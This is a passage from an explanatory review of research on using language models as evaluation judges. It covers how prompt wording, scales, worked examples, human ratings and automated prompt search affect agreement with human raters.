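If A is negative, the judge has moved closer to the human level of strictness and kappa should rise. DeepSeek's neutral average was 0.54 points too high on the scale from 0 to 3, and both extremes made it stricter. Across the seven judges in this analysis, A and the change in kappa correlated at −0.68. Zhang and Li measured the two on separate halves of the queries so that chance errors in the same data could not create the correlation.

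A stricter judge is not necessarily better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Tone changed the quality of the rankings based on the judges' scores by at most 0.011 on a standard measure from 0 to 1. The same wording could also make another judge less accurate. If it lowered every judge's scores by 0.3 points, DeepSeek's scores would go from 0.54 too high to 0.24 too high, but a judge whose scores started 0.05 too high would end up 0.25 too low.

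Rewording a prompt can still lower kappa substantially. One of the three most deferential introductions cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. The other two did not, although a classifier rated them as equally polite, and nobody has explained why. The rude versions also discourage explanations, so even this experiment changes slightly more than tone.

In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, three models judged relevance with a simple prompt and with one that involved a rationale. Each model's verdicts were consistent across the two prompts, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.91, but they matched human judgments less well. Kappa between models and people was 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 between people.

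### Longer and more detailed instructions

Early evidence suggested that long instructions help only strong judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models decide whether answers to quiz questions were correct. Human graders agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so noise in the labels could explain very little of any disagreement between the models and the humans. The researchers tried four prompts, from 45 to 301 tokens (words or parts of words). The two shortest only asked for a verdict, the third added guidelines, and the longest added both guidelines and examples.

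GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed with people about equally well under all four prompts, and slightly better under the detailed ones. The weaker judges got worse as the instructions grew. Thakur and colleagues suggest that these models could not follow so many instructions at once. But length, guidelines and examples increased together, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them made the weaker judges worse.

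Later work supports the narrower claim that asking for many judgements at once does harm. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B check whether answers followed each part of an instruction. They measured agreement with humans using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank every pair of items in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. When the judges answered all the yes/no questions about an answer in one request, tau was 0.17 for both models. With a separate request for each question, it rose to 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama. Judges that answered all the questions together said "yes" too often.

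Length alone does not seem to be the problem. When Huynh and colleagues added context and three examples to their essay-scoring prompts, GPT-4o agreed better with people on every criterion. The same edit did not always help Llama. On one set of essays, it raised GPT-4o's tau for word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51.

More detail can also make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports this as its main result, from tests of rubrics that had been clarified without human labels. Similarly, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made a judge more consistent across prompts but only marginally better at telling items apart.

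Detail helps more when it gives the judge information it lacked. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had a language model expand each search query into a fuller description of what the user wanted, then gave this description to the judge. On TREC's 2019 data, the kappa of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was 0.41 with the bare query and 0.37 with a description written from the query alone. It rose to 0.46 when the model writing the description also saw one document that humans had labelled relevant and one they had labelled irrelevant.

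Robust04, an older TREC collection, has full descriptions written by people. With those, gpt-oss-120b reached a kappa of 0.56, compared with at most 0.44 with generated descriptions. Here too, the judge mattered more than the prompt as long as the prompts were reasonable. Among methods that used the original query, the choice of judge explained 78% of the variation in kappa. When Keller and colleagues included methods that left the query out, kappa ranged from almost zero to 0.6.

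### Scoring out of 5, 10 or 100

Thakur and colleagues, Arabzadeh and Clarke, and Zhang and Li all kept the grading scale fixed within each task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied it. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a perfectly consistent rater could convert scores exactly from one scale to another, for example by doubling a score out of 5 to get a score out of 10.

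Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It splits the variation in scores into real differences between items, differences in how generous the raters are, and leftover error:

$\text{ICC} = \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$.

An ICC of 1 means that the raters give identical scores. Like kappa but unlike correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently harsher. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a judge always scores 1 point lower, the ICC is 0.67. Here, the ICC compares the average of the twelve people's scores with the average of the six models' scores.

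| Benchmark | What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Responses to moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
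| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answer | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Overall, the 0–5 scale beat 0–10 by 0.048 and 0–100 by only 0.013. Its average lead over 0–10 was about 0.03 on similarity and toxicity, which have fairly objective answers, and 0.10 on moral dilemmas and truthfulness, which Li and colleagues class as mixed. On the two most subjective tasks, it was 0.12 better than 0–10 for summaries and 0.05 worse for chatbot answers. The kind of task therefore does not predict the best scale very well.

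These differences may be partly noise. Li and colleagues report no margins of error for them, and an ICC near 0.5 on 25 items has a margin of roughly 0.3 either way. The comparison between scales is more precise than that because every scale was used on the same items, but it is probably not precise enough to choose a scale for each task. The overall figures are higher than most of the individual ones, partly because pooling very different tasks makes the items vary more.

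The weak result for the 0–10 scale may be due more to the human raters than to the models. The six models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on 0–5 (0.950 against 0.944). The ICC for the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while for the six women it stayed at 0.93. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis at four temperature settings for two judges, and 0–5 beat 0–10 every time, but they used the same human ratings throughout, so this check cannot rule out a problem with the human scores.

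The scale does affect the models' own scores on subjective tasks. After the researchers converted the scores to a common range, the ICC between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. On chatbot answers, the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.48. Scores from experiments with different scales are therefore hard to compare, even after conversion.

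The choice of judge again made a bigger difference than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.60 for Mistral 7B to 0.82 for GPT-4o, while switching scales changed each judge's agreement by at most about 0.07.

### Marking essays with 27 prompts

If one part of a prompt mattered most for every judge, developers could concentrate on that part. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, looked for such a part using 153 psychology essays from three British universities. They varied three parts of the prompt separately:

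- **Criteria:** no marking criteria, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** no information about typical marks, the usual distribution of marks, or that distribution plus a warning that language models tend to bunch their scores around the average.
- **Strategy:** give a mark directly, assess three aspects of the essay before combining them, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it.

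Each part has three versions, which makes 27 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked every essay with every prompt. These edits change the task as well as the wording, since a full rubric specifies what the judge should value.

For each judge and prompt, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the judge's marks typically were from the human marker's and gives extra weight to large misses. They then calculated how much of the variation among each judge's 27 errors came from each part of the prompt. For Gemini, the criteria explained 57% of the variation, and the other parts had no significant effect. For GPT, only strategy had a significant effect, explaining 35%. For Claude, strategy explained 32% and calibration 24%.

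So a developer who improved Gemini by rewriting the criteria might gain little from the same work on GPT. But the percentages do not show how much the prompt matters overall. Prompt changes explained 2.0% of the variation in individual essay marks for Gemini and 0.4% for GPT, so GPT's 35% is a share of a small effect. The estimates are also rough, with a 95% interval of 8% to 60% for GPT's 35%. An effect that is significant for one judge but not for another may still be similar in both, and Corsi and colleagues report no direct test of whether the judges differ.

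They also compare the best and worst results at each university with a simple baseline, which gives every essay the average mark.

| University | Smallest error | Largest error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

The worst combinations were less accurate than a method that ignores the essays. The best and worst results always come from different models, so the gaps of 4 to 5 marks between them combine the effects of the judge and the prompt. The gaps are also between the extremes of 81 combinations tested on about 50 essays per university, which exaggerates them further.

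A prompt tuned on one judge may fail on another because it corrects the first judge's particular errors. A warning about bunched scores may help a judge that bunches them, but could make one that already uses the whole scale spread its scores too widely. Marking conventions also differ between the universities, so a judge that suits one set of markers can be too harsh or too generous for another. Gemini's best result at University A and its worst at University B came from nearly the same prompt. Both prompts used the full rubric, the distribution of marks and direct scoring, but only the one at A included the warning about bunching.

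A developer who switches to a new model or a new group of raters therefore needs to check the prompt again on labelled examples. A prompt chosen by automatic search needs the same check. The examples should be separate from those used to choose the prompt. Corsi and colleagues have set aside 611 essays for such a test but have not yet reported the results.

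## How many examples help a judge: tests from 2023 to 2026

A developer who has labelled some items to check a prompt can also put a few of them into the prompt as worked examples. The examples may give the judge information about the raters that the instructions leave out. They also make the prompt longer and more expensive, and they can mislead the judge. Researchers have tested them since 2023, with mixed results.

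### Two experiments from 2023

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether examples reduce position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs with instructions alone, and for 77.5% with three worked examples.

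The gain of ten pairs out of 80 is fairly good evidence of an improvement, unless the examples also changed many other outcomes in both directions.

The three examples were a win for the first answer, a win for the second, and a tie. GPT-4 wrote the verdicts itself, so it could not learn from them what people prefer.

Zheng and colleagues warn that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Two answers from the same model are often about equally good, so a tie can be a reasonable verdict in this test. Seeing a tie among the examples may have made GPT-4 more likely to choose one, which would make it less accurate on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

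The researchers were also unsure whether the examples would introduce new biases, and the longer prompt cost four times as much. They therefore used the zero-shot prompt for their main results, in which GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of votes and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. These figures exclude ties, which include pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. A more consistent GPT-4 might have agreed with experts less often, because more close pairs would have counted.

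In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly measured how often an LLM judge agreed with human preferences. The judge, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, or the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. Each of these three tasks had 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs. For summaries, the researchers kept only pairs on which the human rater had been confident.

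The short instructions contained little more than the question of which response was better, while the detailed ones resembled the guidelines that human raters receive. In some versions, the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers picked the examples by hand to cover a range of topics, and those for the reasoning versions included written reasoning. The table gives agreement in percent.

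| Instructions | Reasoning first | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short | No | 1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Short | No | 2 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Short | Yes | 0 | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | No | 0 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | No | 1 | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Detailed | No | 2 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
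| Detailed | No | 8 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Detailed | Yes | 0 | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | Yes | 1 | 77.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Detailed | Yes | 2 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

Two examples lowered agreement on summaries and helpfulness by 0.3 to 1.2 points under every prompt. On harmlessness, they raised agreement by 2.7 points with short instructions and 1.5 with detailed ones, but lowered it by 0.9 when the judge reasoned first. Lee and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they write that agreement on summaries and helpfulness falls monotonically as examples are added. It sometimes stays level and once rises by 0.1 points.

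Most of these changes are small. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and a drop of half a point could easily be chance, even when measured on the same pairs. The fall from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight examples is too large to be easily explained by chance.

To check whether a badly chosen example could explain a small loss, Lee and colleagues repeated the one-example test on summaries ten times, using the short instructions and a different random example each time. The best of the ten runs reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. The researchers suggest that the model could already judge summaries and helpfulness well enough, so the examples only interfered.

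The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. On summaries, the best prompt for the largest PaLM 2 beat the worst by 8 points, and most of that gap came from the eight-example prompt. The smallest PaLM 2 scored 15 points lower than the largest.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent comparison of prompts with and without examples, although its purpose is to propose a statistical test of whether an LLM judge can stand in for one human rater. The researchers ran the test on 18 judges and 20 datasets, with up to five ways of prompting each judge.

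The test compares two panels of three raters. For each item, a program draws three of the human labels at random to form the first panel, then replaces one of them with the judge's label to form the second. For each kind of panel, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like Cohen's kappa that works for more than two raters. On rating scales, alpha treats a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

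Let $R_h$ be the alpha of the all-human panels and $R_m$ the alpha of the mixed ones. The test tolerates a small loss, equal to a tenth of the disagreement among people. The program calculates

$R_m - R_h + 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$

on 300 random resamples of the items. The decision statistic is the value that only 5% of the results fall below. If it is above zero, the judge passes. For example, if people agree with an alpha of 0.60, the tolerated loss is 0.04, so $R_m$ has to be above 0.56 by enough to rule out luck.

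A mixed panel contains three pairs of raters, and the judge is in two of them. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, then

$R_m = \tfrac{1}{3} R_h + \tfrac{2}{3} A$,

where $A$ is the judge's own chance-corrected agreement with people. A change of 0.02 in $R_m$ therefore corresponds to a change of about 0.03 in the judge's agreement. In the example above, a judge could pass with an $A$ only slightly above 0.54, although two people agree at 0.60. Passing therefore means only that a judge is about as good as one typical rater.

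Omar and colleagues could check the test against known correct labels on one dataset of small photographs. The average human rater labels 94% of these photographs correctly. Of 45 combinations of judge and prompt, nine were at least that accurate, and eight of those nine passed the test. None of the other 36 passed.

Twelve of the datasets contain text, five contain images, two audio and one video. The tasks include rating summaries, detecting irony and choosing the better of two web pages. Agreement among people, measured by alpha, ranges from 0.01 to 0.90. The judges include three Gemini models, four OpenAI models and eleven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge handled only the types of data it can process, which gives 201 combinations of judge and dataset, each tested on 300 items.

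### Five examples against none

The few-shot prompts contained five labelled examples drawn at random. Omar and colleagues compared them with three other prompts that they gave to every judge.

| Prompt | Combinations that passed, out of 201 |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 75 (37.3%) |
| Instructions and five examples | 71 (35.3%) |
| Instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 71 (35.3%) |
| Majority vote of the three prompts above | 83 (41.3%) |

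By this measure, examples did not help. The majority vote did best, but it needs three verdicts for every item. The researchers also tried GEPA, an automatic search for better prompts, on the open models. It passed on 18.8% of combinations, compared with 19.8% for reasoning on the same models. Counting a combination as a pass if any technique succeeds raises the total to 95, but this gives each judge up to five attempts at the same items.

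The effect of examples varied between judges. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, up from 13 without them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 5 of 17, down from 7.

The full results, which give $R_m$ for every judge, dataset and prompt, show a pattern that isn't visible in the pass counts. Five examples raised $R_m$ in 104 of the 201 combinations, lowered it in 71 and left it unchanged (to two decimal places) in 26, with an average change of +0.016. The table shows the eleven datasets where the average changed by at least 0.02. On the other nine, it changed by between −0.018 and +0.015.

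| Dataset | What the raters labelled | Alpha among people | Average change in $R_m$ | Judges up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness in a text | 0.90 | +0.146 | 11 / 0 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | +0.058 | 8 / 1 |
| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse in a conversation | 0.72 | +0.048 | 8 / 3 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of an image caption | 0.87 | +0.041 | 7 / 2 |
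| SOMOS | Quality of synthetic speech | 0.05 | +0.039 | 5 / 1 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness of an argument | 0.31 | +0.032 | 7 / 2 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of a conversation | 0.20 | +0.025 | 9 / 1 |
| 10k-Prompts | Quality of a prompt | 0.37 | −0.027 | 3 / 6 |
| CIFAR-10H | Object in a photograph | 0.88 | −0.028 | 4 / 4 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.60 | −0.030 | 2 / 8 |
| FER+ | Facial expression | 0.51 | −0.037 | 3 / 7 |

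Omar and colleagues report that no judge passed on Loneliness, Measuring-Hate-Speech, Flickr8k-Expert or Persuasion. Examples raised $R_m$ by an average of 0.07 on these four datasets and 0.001 on the other 16. Examples therefore helped most where judges were furthest from the human standard, but the gains there were too small for any judge to pass. Where judges were close to passing, examples were as likely to lower their scores as to raise them.

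This pattern was noticed after the results were in, so it needs a new test. The estimated changes for single judges are also imprecise because they rest on 300 items. A different set of five examples might have given a different result.

The researchers then varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five of the datasets. In most cases, the decision statistic changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail verdicts changed beyond five. Judges were more sensitive to the number of examples on EPIC, a dataset of short texts that people labelled as ironic or not. On SOMOS, two of the Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen examples.

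The SOMOS result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people barely agree about the quality of the recordings (alpha of 0.05). In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random-guessing judge passed the test in most runs when human agreement was at or below that level. They recommend the test only where alpha among people is at least 0.2, a threshold EPIC only just meets.

Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. The researchers ran the three Gemini models at low and high reasoning effort on five datasets, and high effort did better in ten of the fifteen cases.

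### What a judge can learn from examples

The clearest evidence that examples convey the raters' standard comes from Loneliness. The same three people rated every text from 1 to 5 and agreed almost perfectly, so they must have shared a precise idea of what each score meant. With instructions alone, $R_m$ averaged 0.37 across the eleven judges. Asking the judges to reason first raised it to only 0.38, but giving them five examples raised it to 0.51. This suggests that the judges lacked the raters' shared idea of the scores and could not work it out from the annotation guidelines by reasoning.

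GEPA also learns from labelled items, but turns them into instructions. On Loneliness, it raised $R_m$ for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.29 to 0.58, while five examples raised it only to 0.37. GEPA made no difference for the smallest Llama model.

Results on Measuring-Hate-Speech suggest that stronger models have sometimes already learned the standard. Five examples raised $R_m$ by 0.08 to 0.16 for each of the six open models. For the five Gemini and OpenAI models, the change was between −0.03 and +0.01.

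Some of what a judge learns from examples may just be which part of the scale the raters use, for instance that they rarely give the top mark. Zhang and Li found that a judge can agree better with people just by becoming stricter, without getting better at telling good items from bad.

SOMOS probably shows this effect. A judge that guessed, but used each score as often as people do, would have an $A$ of zero and an $R_m$ of about 0.02. With instructions alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro's $R_m$ was −0.14. A judge can do that much worse than guessing only by ranking the recordings almost exactly backwards or, far more likely, by giving scores that are consistently too high or too low. With five examples, $R_m$ rose to 0.03, about the same as guessing. The examples seem to have corrected the judge's use of the scale but barely improved its ability to tell which recordings sound better.

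Examples also show roughly how common each label is, but five are too few to show it well. If people give a certain label to 10% of items, there is a 59% chance that none of five random examples will have it (0.9 to the fifth power). With fifteen examples, the chance is 21%. A developer can instead state the proportions in the instructions. Corsi and colleagues did this with essay marks, but it had a significant effect only on Claude.

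Examples can also show a judge how to format its verdict. This should help a judge that often gives unreadable answers, but none of these experiments measured that effect separately. It could not have helped in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, who compared the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word instead of reading its written verdict. This ruled out one of the main ways examples could have raised agreement, which may partly explain why they helped so little.

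### How examples can mislead

Randomly chosen examples often have a lopsided mix of labels. If two labels are equally common, a random set of five will have at least four examples with the same label 37.5% of the time. A judge whose answers follow this mix will give that label too often. This could plausibly explain some of the losses that Omar and colleagues found, but they did not test it.

A bias towards the answer labelled "1" cannot easily explain the losses in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, because they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Let $d$ be how strongly the judge favours answer A on its merits, and let $b$ be a constant pull towards whichever answer is labelled "1". The judge gives A a probability of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(d+b)$ when A comes first and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(d-b)$ when it comes second. The average of the two is above one half exactly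 when $d$ is positive, whatever the value of $b$. An example that added the same pull towards "1" on every pair would therefore not have changed any verdict.

Swapping the order of the answers protects against bias only when a judge compares them. When it scores one answer at a time, there is no order to swap, so a bias towards a particular score affects the results uncorrected.

A judge may also anchor on an example, copying its score or reasoning even when the new item is different. The closest measured result is about judges being misled by the answers they grade. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten maths questions, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. When they told it to solve the problem first, it still failed in 6 trials, often by repeating the mistake in the answer it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate request and was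 then given that solution as a reference, it failed in 3. GPT-4 was evidently swayed by wrong material in its prompt, but these experiments did not test whether a misleading example has the same effect.

The order of the examples may also matter, for instance if a judge gives more weight to the last one. None of the three experiments reports testing this.

Examples make some models worse judges, so a developer who uses a small model cannot assume that they are harmless. On CIFAR-10H, five examples cut $R_m$ for Llama 3.2 11B Vision from 0.81 to 0.51, while no other judge lost more than 0.06. The same model lost 0.20 on facial expressions. It may have confused the example photographs with the one it had to label, though nobody has checked. The score of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 0.36 to 0.12 on prompt quality but rose from 0.24 to 0.44 on abusive conversations.

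Too many examples could also distract a judge from its instructions. This is the obvious explanation for the 7.6-point loss with eight examples, since Lee and colleagues confirmed that the whole prompt fitted within the model's limit. The 2026 judges mostly handled fifteen examples, so the problem may mainly affect older models. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, and nobody has repeated the 2023 test with a current model.

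A final hypothesis is that examples containing only an answer may lead a judge to reason less, because it imitates their brevity. Omar and colleagues tested examples and reasoning in separate prompts, so their results don't show the effect of combining them. Lee and colleagues combined them, using examples that included reasoning. Agreement on summaries still fell from 78.0% to 76.8% with two examples, about as much as it fell without any reasoning, and brevity cannot explain that loss. A direct test would prompt a judge to reason, give it the same examples with and without written reasoning, and compare its verdicts on the same items.

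## Human labels used without training: ratings in the prompt, prompt search and combined judges

Ordinary worked examples show a judge how people rated other items. A developer can also use human labels in more targeted ways without training the judge. They can give the judge labels that concern the request it is judging, use labels to search for a better prompt, or use them to decide how to combine the scores of several judges.

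### Ratings of other answers to the same request

An AI agent that writes emails or posts for a user may reveal private details. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of such messages. Each item has a request and two messages that language models wrote in response. Annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. They also chose the better message and explained why. At least three people rated each of the 200 test items.

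The researchers put these ratings into the prompts of four judges, two Gemini models and two GPT models. The judges then assessed new messages that other models had written for the same requests. With the ratings, kappa rose for all six pairs of judges, with the average going from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

Judges that all follow the same ratings will agree with one another more even if the ratings are wrong, so this result is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers tested accuracy separately by carefully labelling 30 of the test items (60 messages) themselves and comparing the judges with those labels.

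| What the judge saw | Leaks (kappa) | Omissions (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Ratings of the other message only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Ratings of both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge, only the annotators' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The third condition isn't a fair test of prediction, because the prompt includes the annotators' verdicts on the message being judged. Copying their majority verdict would score 0.62 on leaks, slightly more than the judges did. GPT-5.5 beat that majority with 0.67 when it saw only the ratings of the other message, but it fell to 0.59 when it also saw the ratings of the message it was judging. This drop is consistent with GPT-5.5 giving up some of its own correct verdicts to follow the annotators'. The judges can't have only copied, though, since they beat the majority label on omissions.

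The second condition is fairer, and Tamber and colleagues consider it more representative of real use. All four judges improved on leaks, by 0.06 to 0.13. On omissions, two improved a lot and two got slightly worse. Even in this condition, the ratings may reveal some of the answers. Annotators mostly noticed omissions by comparing the two messages, so a note that one message lacks a date suggests that the other has it. With only 60 messages, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2, although the comparison between conditions is more precise because both use the same messages.

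The method requires people to rate a couple of answers to every request, so it can't help with requests that have no rated answers. It is practical for a fixed set of requests that a developer reuses to test or train models. As a training signal for small models, the judge with ratings worked better than a generative reward model trained on the same labels.

### Instructions that contradict a judge's training

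In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges acted on information in the prompt when classifying user requests as safe or unsafe.

They first gave the judges missing facts. The test used 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, which are hard to classify without knowing what the new terms mean. Adding a short explanation of the terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) The gain was 0.09 for gpt-oss, while Qwen3 got slightly worse. Explanations taken from other requests made no notable difference, so the gain was not simply due to the extra text. They also explained regional terms in 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. This had no consistent benefit, probably because most judges could already interpret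 the terms.

They then changed the rules. One new policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, including a request for self-harm resources. On the multilingual requests, following these policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, so they missed at least two thirds of the necessary changes. With the standard policy, they were about as accurate as with no policy. The judges had apparently been using the idea of safety they learned in training, which happened to match the standard policy.

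The judges could understand the new rules. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked for a label of "1" or "2" under the same definitions, the judges responded more than twice as strongly to the changes. Most judges could apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, but the Claude models and one small model, Tiny Aya, misclassified 15% to 45% of the requests that were really dangerous but had nothing to do with sport.

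These results are compatible with the gains in PrivacyAlign. Whether a message leaks something depends on who is writing to whom, and without the ratings the four judges often disagreed. The ratings probably gave the judges information they lacked more than they contradicted what the judges already held. Neither experiment shows whether labelled examples could change a judge's standard when a written policy fails to, which would be worth testing.

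High agreement can hide this failure. If a new policy changes 15% of the labels, a judge that applies the old policy perfectly will still match 85% of the new labels. A developer with unusual standards should therefore check the judge on the items whose labels those standards change.

### Examples from one rater

Most judges are supposed to predict what people in general would say. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict each person's verdicts from examples of that person's earlier ones.

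Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could call a pair neutral. Each task had 21 annotators, who judged 100 pairs each. Forty of those pairs supplied the examples, and the other 60 were for testing. The researchers tested four models with one, two, four or eight examples. Some versions also included the annotator's spoken explanation of each verdict, a log of the annotator's clicks, or both, which made 64 combinations in total.

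| What the judge saw | Harmlessness (% agreement) | Helpfulness (% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Verdicts | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Verdicts and click logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Verdicts and explanations | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| All three | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Explanations improved the results, while click logs made them worse. Across all the combinations, the average gain over using no examples was 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The largest gain was 9.9 points on harmlessness, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that included explanations. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness.

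Part of the gain comes from using each annotator's own examples. When He and colleagues took the examples from other annotators instead, agreement was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the benefit is small, since a program that always gave each annotator's most common verdict would have done about as well as PersonaJudge, with no significant difference on either task.

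The researchers also point to the pairs on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judges matched the annotator on about 36% of these. A program that always predicted the majority verdict would match none, but that is too low a baseline, since guessing at random among three verdicts would match 33%.

### Searching for a better prompt with HPSS

People or models wrote the prompts in most of the experiments so far, and nobody revised them in the light of the results. Prompt search automates the revision. A program tries many prompts on a labelled sample and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, built a search specifically for LLM judges. It varies eight parts of the prompt:

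| Part of the prompt | Options |
|---|---|
| Scoring scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50 or 1–100 |
| Worked examples | 0, 3, 5 or 10 |
| Criteria | None, written by people, or written by the judge |
| Reference answer | None, written by the judge beforehand, or written along with the score |
| Explanation | None, before the score, or after it |
| Evaluation steps | None, or written by the judge |
| Extra criteria for each item | None, or written by the judge |
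| Order of the task, the rules and the material | Six possible orders |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 12,960 possible prompts. HPSS tests only 71 of them for each quality it has to judge, such as coherence. It works as follows:

1. The program scores a hand-written prompt from MT-Bench on the labelled sample. It then changes one part at a time, which takes another 20 tests.
2. From these results it estimates the advantage of each option, meaning how much better a prompt does with that option than with the average option for the same part.
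3. It keeps a small group of the best prompts and creates new ones in two ways. It either changes one part of a prompt in the group or jumps to the untested combination whose options have the highest total advantage.
4. It scores each new prompt on the labelled sample, then updates the advantages and the group.
5. After 71 tests, it returns the prompt with the best score.

When the program changes a single part, it doesn't always pick the option that currently looks best, because early estimates can be wrong. The probability of switching from option $c$ to option $j$ increases with

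$B = A_j - A_c + \lambda\sqrt{\ln t / M_j}$,

where $A$ is an option's estimated advantage, $t$ is the number of search steps so far, $M_j$ is how often option $j$ has appeared, and $\lambda$ sets the value of trying something new. After 30 steps, an option that has appeared once gets a bonus of 1.84λ, while one that has appeared 20 times gets 0.41λ. An option that did badly on its first try will therefore probably get another.

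Wen and colleagues used half of each dataset for the search and the other half for testing. They measured Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the human raters rank the items in the same order. The table compares the test-half results of the MT-Bench prompt with those of the prompts that HPSS found.

| What the judge scored | GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench prompt | GPT-4o-mini, HPSS | Qwen2.5 14B, MT-Bench prompt | Qwen2.5 14B, HPSS |
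|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.432 | 0.564 | 0.454 | 0.560 |
| Chat replies | 0.562 | 0.740 | 0.511 | 0.697 |
| Text about hotels | 0.346 | 0.431 | 0.321 | 0.366 |
| Text about restaurants | 0.335 | 0.405 | 0.241 | 0.398 |
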